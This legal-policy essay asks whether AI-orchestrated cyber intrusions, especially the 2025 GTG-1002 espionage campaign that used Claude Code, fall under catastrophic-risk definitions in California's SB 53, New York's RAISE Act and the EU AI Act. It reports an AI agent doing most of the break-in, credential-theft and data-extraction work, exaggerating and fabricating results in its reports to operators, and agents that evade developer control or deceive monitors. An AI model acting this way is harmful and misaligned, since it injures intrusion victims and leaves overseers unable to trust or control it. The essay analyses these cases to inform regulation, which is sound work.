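# Whether AI-orchestrated intrusions meet the legal definitions of catastrophic risk

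## What the California, New York and EU texts require

An AI-orchestrated intrusion is a break-in to computer systems in which AI agents plan and carry out most of the steps. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. AI companies and investigators have documented such intrusions since 2025, including some in 2026 in which agents acted against their developers' wishes. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules for the companies that build the most capable models, and each set of rules relies on a definition of very severe risk. Do the intrusions so far meet those definitions? Where they don't, which part do they fail, and how much of the answer depends on wording that nobody has settled?

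California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025) calls it a pared-back successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's rules are in its AI Act and in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act.

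The three texts place duties on the developer of the model. Ordinary criminal law already covers the person who breaks into a network. The definitions in the texts determine which risks the developer has to assess and which events it has to report, so a criminal gang's intrusion is relevant here only because of the model the gang used.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California and New York define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. California's definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted bill. New York's appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that replaced the RAISE Act's first version. Both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous property loss that arises in a particular way from a developer's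 work with a frontier model. The definition has six tests.

1. Covered model and developer. The model must be a frontier model, meaning a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output, adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. New York adds that the model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.
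2. Listed conduct. The model must do one of a few listed things. Helping at an expert level with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is on the list but has no bearing on intrusions. Two entries do. Under the autonomy element, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Under the evasion element, it evades the control of its frontier developer or user. Either one is enough.
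3. Material contribution. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must contribute materially to the harm.
4. Harm threshold. The harm in prospect must reach one of two levels: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or loss worth over $1 billion.
5. Single-incident element. That harm must arise from one incident.
6. Exclusions. The definition leaves out risks from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software where the model did not contribute materially.

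The last exclusion adds little to the third test. Agents routinely run ordinary hacking tools, but the exclusion helps a developer only if the model's own part was immaterial. It also matters little whether the model was on sale at the time of the conduct. Both laws define "deploy" to exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but catastrophic risk also covers risks from development, storage and use, so conduct during a company's own tests can count.

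Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its size, but the laws reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates. The computing threshold is harder for outsiders to check, since developers seldom publish how much computing power a model took. California's legislators evidently saw this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, favoring versions that outsiders can verify.

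The second test is harder to apply because neither statute defines "cyberattack". In everyday use the word covers almost any hostile break-in, including one that only copies files, but some international lawyers reserve "attack" for operations that injure people or damage things. The everyday sense fits the statutes better because they deal with crime and public safety. Even under the stricter sense, an agent that stole data might still be covered by the word "theft".

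"Meaningful" is also undefined, and it probably matters more than any other word in the test. Suppose a human operator picks the target, approves a handful of steps and leaves the rest to the agent. One could argue that the approvals were real decisions, so there was meaningful human intervention and the test is not met. One could also argue that approving work he has barely read is not meaningful supervision. The statutes also do not specify whose oversight counts. An attacker who watches his agent closely is a human supervising it, although this is hardly what a safety law would normally mean by supervision. On the plain wording his supervision seems to count, which would put many closely managed crimes outside the autonomy element, however destructive they were.

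The bill's history suggests a demanding test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its July analysis *SB 53* (2025), described a version that covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no requirement of autonomy. For other crimes, that version required "limited human intervention". Legislators then dropped "assist" and required "no meaningful" human involvement for both cyberattacks and other crimes. The July wording would have covered a human hacker with a very capable AI assistant, but the enacted wording covers him only if the assistant was, in substance, working alone.

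The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), is only weak evidence for a looser reading of the change. It explains the list of conduct by pointing to models that operate "with minimal or no human prompting", but the same sentence appeared in the July analysis, before the change was made.

The evasion element requires neither autonomy nor a crime, but under both statutes the *model* must evade control, and it can be unclear whether the model or its user has done so. A person who tricks a model into ignoring its safety training has got around the developer's controls, but it is at least arguable that the model has not evaded them, since it is doing what its user wants. An agent that breaks out of a test environment to finish a task fits the element much better.

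The two harm figures are alternatives, so injuries that fall short of one cannot be added to losses that fall short of the other. Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible", so stolen software or trade secrets can count as well as wrecked machines. Both exclude a fall in the value of equity, so a drop in a listed company's share price after a breach does not count, though it may be the largest loss. The laws leave room for argument over whether an owner loses property when an intruder copies a database but leaves the original, how large that loss would be, and whether clean-up costs and lost business qualify. Neither law gives a method of valuation.

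The single-incident element also became stricter before enactment. The July bill referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law refers only to a "single incident". This matters for a campaign against many victims over several weeks. A prosecutor could have added the losses together as one scheme under the July wording. Now someone has to argue that the whole campaign was one incident, and a defendant can reply that the legislature considered broader words and removed them. Legislators did broaden the definition in another respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

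### A risk is different from an incident

These provisions define a risk, meaning something that might happen, so an event can be good evidence of it even if the harm falls far below the threshold. Investigators can learn a good deal about the risk of a crash from two airliners passing within a few meters of each other, even though nobody died. Similarly, an intrusion that costs its victims $5 million may show that the model behind it could foreseeably contribute to a loss of over $1 billion. Whether it does depends on facts such as how much the agent did without human help, what stopped it, and whether a bigger target would have been any harder to breach.

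Catastrophic risks and reportable incidents trigger different duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also summarize its assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of such models, by default every three months. An intrusion that reveals a catastrophic risk is relevant to all of these duties even if nobody has to report it as an incident. Neither statute attaches a probability to "foreseeable and material", so developers have considerable discretion over how much to infer from one intrusion.

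Reporting depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which includes the same four kinds of incident in both laws. California's legislators narrowed three of them between July and September 2025, and those changes help to interpret the fourth.

| Kind of critical safety incident | As enacted | In the July 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) | Someone gains access to, alters or removes the weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results | Same acts, with no harm required |
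| Materialized risk | Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Same wording |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same conduct, with no need to demonstrate increased risk |

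The weights and loss-of-control categories are hard to satisfy because both require bodily injury, which is rare in computer intrusions. One injured person would be enough for either, but a purely financial loss would not be, however large.

The deception category is the only one that requires no harm. But the model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a victim or a website does not qualify, and the deception has to reveal something about catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to draw out this sort of deception. If a developer is testing a model's hacking skill and the model unexpectedly hides its actions from the people monitoring it, the exception arguably does not apply.

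SB 53 has a second, slightly wider set of definitions for its whistleblower protections. They apply to foundation models generally, not only frontier models, and they include breaches of model weights that cause property damage. An employee could therefore be protected for disclosing an event that the company has no duty to report.

### Two readings of "materialization"

For most intrusions, the duty to report depends on whether there was "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a phrase with two possible readings.

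On the narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses occur. The definition covers only risks of harm on that scale, so any lesser harm means that a different, smaller risk has materialized.

On the broad reading, any harm counts if it comes from the kind of event that the definition describes. For example, the risk materializes when an agent carries out an autonomous cyberattack that could foreseeably have caused a billion-dollar loss. Any harm that follows results from that materialization, even if defenders contain the attack after a few thousand dollars of damage. The event must still have carried a real prospect of catastrophe, so the broad reading does not cover every minor intrusion.

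The legislature's analysts mostly wrote as if the narrow reading were right. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 53* (2025), described catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which plainly doesn't cover an event that causes $10 million in damage. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), refers to protocols for the "materialization" of catastrophic harms and describes the reporting system as covering critical safety incidents that "have materialized" through use of the models. However, these are staff summaries for legislators, and the Senate's description is loose even for a summary. It treats the risk and the event as the same thing, and it leaves out serious injuries.

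Both Assembly analyses also mention that recent amendments had cut back "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm". This does not prove the narrow reading, because the remark cannot be about the category of materialized risk, which already required harm in July, in the same words. It fits the breach of model weights, which previously required no harm. The amendments show that legislators wanted fewer reports, but not how much harm a materialized risk requires.

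A better argument for the narrow reading comes from how the categories fit together. In July, loss of control of a model was reportable if it damaged property, but legislators had removed property damage by September. Evading control is also on the list of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. If any amount of property damage from such an event counted as a materialized risk, much of what the legislators removed from one category would become reportable again under another. A defender of the broad reading can answer that not all of it would, because most losses of control carry no realistic prospect of a billion-dollar loss. That is a fair answer, but it leaves the amendment with little effect.

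The argument for the broad reading is based on SB 53's purpose. The bill's findings describe timely reports as a way of informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A duty that begins only after more than 50 casualties or a loss of at least $1 billion gives no early warning, and the state would presumably already know about such an event. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, while New York's text has no such instruction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the mechanism should catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes".

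That last phrase is weaker evidence than it appears, because it was already in the July analysis, when the weights and deception categories were broad enough to provide early warnings without the materialized-risk category. The committee also gave the discovery that a model had helped to develop a bioweapon as an example of an incident requiring immediate notice. That discovery could come before anyone was hurt, so the example fits neither reading well.

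On balance, the narrow reading fits the text better, though the broad one fits the purpose better, and a court that started from the text would probably adopt the narrow reading. The uncertainty could last for some time. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders cannot see which reading developers follow in practice. The first anonymized summary from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives that state's reports, is due in January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. New York's office could settle the question by making rules to implement the state's law. SB 53 gives California's office a much more limited power to designate federal reporting standards as substitutes for the state's own. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology will not settle the question either, because it covers which developers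 and models count as "frontier" but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The EU's definitions

The EU rules cover similar dangers without specifying a number of deaths or an amount of losses. They impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The regulator can also include other models based on factors such as their number of users.

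Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in three parts, which *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) restates as essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and use it.

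A company that follows the code does not have to prove all this for hacking, because the code lists "cyber offence" among four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic. Samwald and colleagues define it as risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems such as infrastructure. A model can enable such attacks by making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started, or by significantly increasing the damage they can do. The examples include automatically discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, operational use and scaling up attacks.

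Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it matters whether the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The code uses the word "enabling", so a model that makes a human hacker far more effective presents the same listed risk as one that hacks alone. The code treats human oversight as one of many factors that can make a risk larger or smaller, as are a model's access to tools and the balance between attackers and defenders. California's earlier wording, "conduct or assist", was closer to the European approach than the law the state eventually passed.

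The code also lists "loss of control", the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is the closest EU counterpart to the evasion element. The remaining two risks concern weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

The EU test sets no damage figure, so an intrusion can meet it without causing a billion dollars of damage. But the outcome is harder to predict, because "large-scale", "sophisticated" and "significant" are matters of degree. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an intrusion into 20 companies is large-scale. The code's recitals help somewhat. They call for a reading that serves the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and where the list of risks is in doubt, they point back to the probability and severity of harm. Both points favor including a borderline case.

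Like the American laws, the AI Act defines incidents separately from risks. It requires providers of these models to report a "serious incident" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough to meet the definition, which sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property.

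Whether a break-in qualifies under Article 3(49) depends on what it led to, because a break-in is not itself one of the four outcomes. Stealing personal data might infringe fundamental-rights obligations, and a ransomware attack on a hospital might seriously harm people's health. The code, however, sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach" as if the breach itself were one of the outcomes. Where the two texts conflict, the Act prevails, since any definition in Article 3 overrides the code's glossary.

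The code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and a near miss that suggests a model's risks are no longer acceptable can oblige the company to reassess its whole safety framework. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent term. Their deception category covers a few of the same events, but any other near miss matters in those states only as evidence of a catastrophic risk.

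### Dates, deadlines and amendments

Most of SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Neither state definition was binding in 2025, so applying them to an intrusion that year shows only what they would have covered. The same is true of New York's definition for an intrusion in 2026.

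In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger stops a company from delaying its report by not reaching a conclusion, but it does not widen the four categories of incident. In both states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

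The wording of SB 53 may still change. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, linked the request to an intrusion by OpenAI's own models, and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quoted the company as wanting the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards". The following month Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considered the gap in its coverage a mistake. The wording set out above is from September 2025, and it is unclear whether the law has since been amended.

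New York's definitions look stable. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published in November, quotes the same definition of catastrophic risk from the codified law. Some of the administration seems to have moved, however. The January bill put the responsible office inside the Department of Financial Services, but a new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, opened the registration portal on November 10.

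| Text | Applies from | When the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred |
| AI Act (EU) | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay after a serious incident |

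## The 2025 espionage campaign: what the agents did and what people decided

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for programming and other computer work. Over the next ten days its investigators traced the activity to a group they call GTG-1002, banned accounts as they found them, and alerted the authorities and affected organizations. The main account of the case is Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

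The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's figure of at least 30 breached organizations is the number of targets. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic expressed high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group.

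The autonomy element in SB 53 requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in this campaign, so it more plausibly meets the element than the extortion case Anthropic had described that summer, in which people were still directing operations. The element applies only hypothetically, because Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks after Anthropic spotted the campaign.

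### Who decided what

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small jobs, gave them to several instances of Claude, and kept track of the results. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Very little | Which organizations to target |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | The general direction |
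| 3. Finding weaknesses | Found weaknesses, then prepared and tested ways to use them | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected login credentials, tested them and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use the credentials, at least on the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | What data to take in the end |
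| 6. Records and handover | Wrote up the whole operation | Apparently, whether to pass the access on to other teams |

Between the first phase and the last, Claude typically worked alone for hours before reaching what Anthropic calls an authorization gate, where a person reviewed a written summary of its findings. In its post, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions "per hacking campaign". A campaign here seems to mean the work on one target, since the full report describes operators starting campaigns by entering a target. If so, completing the work on all 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 such decisions. The true number must be lower because most of the attempts failed, but it was probably far more than six.

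Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described these moments to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to The Verge's account of the interview, the operators told Claude things like "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue", and sometimes asked whether it was sure.

Anthropic's account is unclear on two details that affect the legal answer. According to its overview, people authorized the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, but its description of the fourth phase limits this to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second description is right, Claude used stolen credentials to enter ordinary systems without human approval. The overview also says people made the final decisions about what data to take. But in a worked example, Claude had already created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed them. It is unclear whether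 the data had left the victim's network by then.

### Minutes of review against hours of work

Anthropic titled its main description of the operation "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that human intervention occurred "at strategic junctures" and that human oversight was concentrated at "strategic decision gates". Anthropic therefore used all three of the statutory nouns to describe what the attackers did. It was writing for security teams and had no reason to choose its words with SB 53 in mind, but its account makes it hard to argue that oversight, intervention and supervision were absent, so the dispute is over whether they were meaningful.

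The best figures on how much of the time was human come from two timed examples in the report. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and getting into a system, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review and approval. The human share is the human minutes divided by the total of human and AI minutes, so it is lowest when the shortest review is paired with the longest AI run and highest when the longest review is paired with the shortest run.

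| Example | Lowest human share | Both times at the short end | Both times at the long end | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in (60–240 minutes of AI work, 2–10 of human work) | 0.8% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| Data extraction (120–360 minutes of AI work, 5–20 of human work) | 1.4% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 14.3% |

If longer jobs generally needed longer reviews, people contributed about 3 to 5% of the time, well below the 10 to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic attributes to them. The two figures may be consistent, because the examples leave out choosing targets and building the framework, and effort is not necessarily measured in time. But both may understate the human part, because Anthropic could observe only what happened on Claude. It could not time work done elsewhere, such as testing a password by hand or discussing a target with superiors.

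Even an exact figure would not show whether the oversight was meaningful. A judge may take five minutes to sign a search warrant that the police spent two days preparing. Those five minutes matter because the search cannot lawfully go ahead without the judge's approval, but they provide little oversight if the judge signs every warrant unread. Assessing the oversight requires knowing whether the judge understands the requests, can refuse them, and sometimes does.

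The estimate of 80 to 90% has a similar problem. It measures the tactical work of carrying out the attack, but most of the oversight falls in the remainder. An operation could be 99% automated on this measure while a person still decided every escalation.

GTG-1002's operators did fairly well by the standard of the judge on the power to refuse. They could stop the work at each gate, and Klein's "Don't continue" suggests they sometimes did. They did less well on understanding. Claude at times made several requests a second, too fast for anyone to follow each step, so the operators had to rely on summaries Claude had written.

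Those summaries were unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made data up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work or by presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein said in the same interview, also quoted in Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, that Claude's exaggerations were "what required the human review". This is probably the strongest evidence that the oversight was meaningful. If the operators had approved everything unread, false leads would have wasted their effort and made the operation less effective.

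A bill from the same session gives some idea of what California's legislators meant by human oversight of AI. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure would have had to have a person monitor the system in real time and approve its actions in advance. Where advance approval would be too disruptive, periodic review would do instead. GTG-1002's operators fell short of the main rule because they did not follow the work in real time, but they arguably did more than the fallback requires, since they approved the major steps beforehand. The comparison carries limited weight because SB 833 did not pass in 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) lists it as pending in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which postponed a hearing on it that August.

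### Limited, minimal and no meaningful oversight

The phrase in SB 53 predates the changes of summer 2025 and goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed. In June 2024, one kind of critical harm in that bill involved a model "autonomously engaging in conduct" that would be a serious or violent felony, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The version that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), instead covered crimes by a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Both versions listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately, with no autonomy test.

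SB 53 as enacted keeps the three nouns of the 2024 bill but replaces "limited" with "no meaningful", and it applies the phrase to cyberattacks as well. GTG-1002 would easily have met the "limited" standard, because its operators "maintained minimal engagement and supervision", according to a client summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The legislature had passed a bill with "limited" a year earlier and then chose a stricter phrase, which is a strong argument that even slight supervision can take an attack outside the definition.

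On the other hand, the legislature did not write "no human oversight", and it did not return to "autonomously". The word "meaningful" must have some effect, and the natural reading is that a token click does not count as oversight. The enacted standard therefore lies somewhere between "limited" and "none". A court would have to decide whether choosing the victim, approving the break-in and approving what to steal amount to more than token involvement. They probably do, because a senior officer would normally reserve those decisions for himself if all the hackers were human.

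### Whether an attacker's supervision counts

All of this assumes that supervision by the attacker counts as "meaningful" oversight. One could argue that it doesn't, because meaningful oversight has to come from someone who is trying to keep the model's conduct within acceptable limits, and a spy checking that the theft is going well is not doing that. On this view, Claude had no meaningful oversight, at least until Anthropic intervened.

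The best support for this view is one of the legislature's own findings. In AGORA's copy of the enacted bill, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and its examples include "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". Every malicious use involves a malicious person, so if that person's attention is enough to take an attack outside the definition, the definition leaves out much of the hacking that worried the legislature. Oddly, it would also cover an amateur who leaves an agent running unattended but not an intelligence service that reviews its agents' work.

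The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned, in a September 2025 analysis, that malicious entities, "including state-sponsored actors", could use AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities to launch large-scale attacks. That fairly describes GTG-1002, but the passage is background on AI risks and does not interpret the definition of catastrophic risk.

The statute's text suggests that a criminal's supervision of a model counts as human supervision. The autonomy element uses only the word "human", while the next entry in the list, the evasion element, names the model's "frontier developer or user". Legislators evidently knew how to specify whose control mattered, and when they did so they included the user, without requiring that the user be well-meaning. It would be strange if a criminal's control of a model counted under the evasion element but his supervision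 of it counted for nothing under the autonomy element.

The finding also keeps its meaning under this reading, because the definition still covers an amateur who starts an agent to carry out an attack and leaves it unattended, which is surely a malicious use. It also covers people who get expert-level help from a model in creating biological and other weapons of mass destruction, however closely they supervise it. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". SB 53's autonomy element has no such exception for conduct that a user requested, so ordering an attack should not by itself count as supervising it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a model that "autonomously initiates a cyberattack", but the statute does not require the model to start the attack as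 well as carry it out.

There is also a policy argument for counting the attacker. The Assembly committee quoted advice from the governor's working group on frontier models that lawmakers should focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond that posed by earlier technologies. State hackers broke into companies long before they had Claude. A frontier model might add attacks that need nobody to run them, and the autonomy element is limited to that case. But the scale of an attack can also be new. Anthropic wrote that the framework let the group work at a scale normally associated with state campaigns while its people were barely involved. An operation that once needed a large team and now needs a few people making occasional decisions surely poses some marginal risk.

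The argument from the finding is weaker in New York. The text published by the New York State Senate contains a nearly identical finding, but it ends at "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" and does not mention malicious uses or hacking. Both states use the same operative definition, but a New York court could interpret it differently because of this omission. It might equally look to California, where the wording originated.

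The protective reading, which counts only oversight by a well-meaning person, also leaves room for dispute. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for that role, since it was monitoring for misuse, detected the campaign, and shut down accounts over ten days. A developer could argue that any intrusion it was in a position to catch took place under its oversight. That argument is weak here because the attack had been going on for some time, and had presumably already succeeded against some targets, before Anthropic noticed it. Faster detection would make the argument much stronger, and the autonomy element would then depend on how good the developer's monitoring was.

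An attacker's supervision probably counts. The finding shows what worried the legislature, but courts usually give operative text priority over a preamble. The definition itself uses an unqualified word where the entry below it uses a qualified one. SB 53's instruction to construe the law liberally makes the other view defensible, but not better.

### Single acts or the whole campaign

The definition applies to "conduct" by the model, and GTG-1002's campaign contained a great deal of it. People started the campaign and approved its main escalations, but most of the individual acts had no human involvement.

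Some of those acts look like cyberattacks or thefts in themselves. Claude tested exploits on live systems before anyone had approved the break-in. It seems to have entered some systems with stolen credentials on its own initiative. In the database example, it extracted password data and set up a hidden account before any human review. A prosecutor could charge a human hacker separately for several of these acts.

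The argument for looking at acts rests on the text, which requires the harm to arise from a single incident "involving" a model that engages in unsupervised conduct. An incident can involve such conduct even if it also includes other conduct. A few approvals early in the operation should not exempt everything that follows.

If the test applied to each request that Claude sent, almost any use of an agent in hacking would satisfy it, even one in which a person checked the results every few minutes. Nearly every supervised activity has unsupervised moments; bricklayers can have meaningful supervision without a site manager watching them lay each brick. Applying the test to each request would also mean that the change from "limited" to "no meaningful" had no effect.

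A sensible middle course is to ask whether a person decided on the act that caused the harm. If the damage comes from the publication of stolen files, the relevant conduct was supervised, because a person approved taking them. But if Claude corrupts a hospital's database while exploring a network between two approval points, nobody approved that act or knew it was about to happen, and the operators' earlier permission to enter the network is weak supervision of it. The same campaign could therefore meet the autonomy element for one kind of harm but not another. The harm from espionage lies mainly in the loss of the data, so GTG-1002 would mostly not meet the element, with some doubt about anything Claude took before the review.

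### Oversight, intervention and supervision

The statutory phrase requires all three forms of human involvement to be absent, just as "no tea, coffee, or milk" in ordinary English means that none of them is available. Any one meaningful form of involvement is therefore enough to take the conduct outside the definition. Reading the phrase to require the absence of only one would need different grammar and produce strange results. An attacker who watched every step and saw no need to step in would count as absent because there was no intervention.

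Lawyers who summarize California's law tend to keep only one of its three nouns for human involvement. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) refers to conduct without "meaningful human oversight", while Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* has "without meaningful human intervention". They evidently take the three words to express one idea, which may be right. But an attacker who watches every step without stepping in would count as human involvement under Goodwin's wording and not under the Forum's. New York kept the full phrase when it amended its law in 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows, so lawyers in both states have to interpret all three words.

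For GTG-1002, the case for human intervention is the strongest of the three, because the attack would not have continued without people's approvals. The case for supervision is also reasonably strong, because people chose the targets and set the direction. The case for oversight is the weakest, because they saw the work mainly through Claude's own reports. Anyone arguing that the campaign met the autonomy element has to rebut all three.

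### Doubts about the evidence

This analysis has so far taken Anthropic's figures at face value, but many security researchers did not. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was. Some critics thought Anthropic was advertising. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being played by people seeking "regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

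Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organizations could use to check whether the same attackers had targeted them. The Stack quoted a consultant who made the same complaint and added that the report gave no evidence for blaming China. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported a suspicion that Anthropic had played down the human role. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* recounts that critics did not think a few break-ins out of dozens of attempts showed a dangerous new capability.

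Anthropic's post originally gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The post lists no later edits. The full report already addressed some of the criticism by disclosing the AI's fabricated results and Anthropic's limited view of what the attackers were doing elsewhere. According to the report, Anthropic also gave information to the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations, so some people outside the company may have seen evidence that the public has not. But this does not help independent researchers check the estimate of 80 to 90%.

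The correction matters because Anthropic relied heavily on speed, writing that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Several requests a second is still too fast for a person typing, so the corrected figure supports the claim that software was driving the work, but it does not show how closely anyone was overseeing that software. Ordinary scanning programs have sent requests faster than any human for decades, often with an attentive operator at the keyboard.

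Most of the doubts support the same legal answer. If the operators did more than Anthropic reported, their oversight was more meaningful, and the campaign more clearly fails the autonomy element. The low success rate bears less on autonomy, because an agent can fail at a task with nobody watching it, and more on how much harm such a campaign could foreseeably cause. Tentler's objection concerned the models of 2025 and would be weak evidence about an intrusion by a later model. The critics therefore leave the likely answer intact and remove much of the support for the opposite answer, which requires Claude to have been at least as independent as Anthropic believed.

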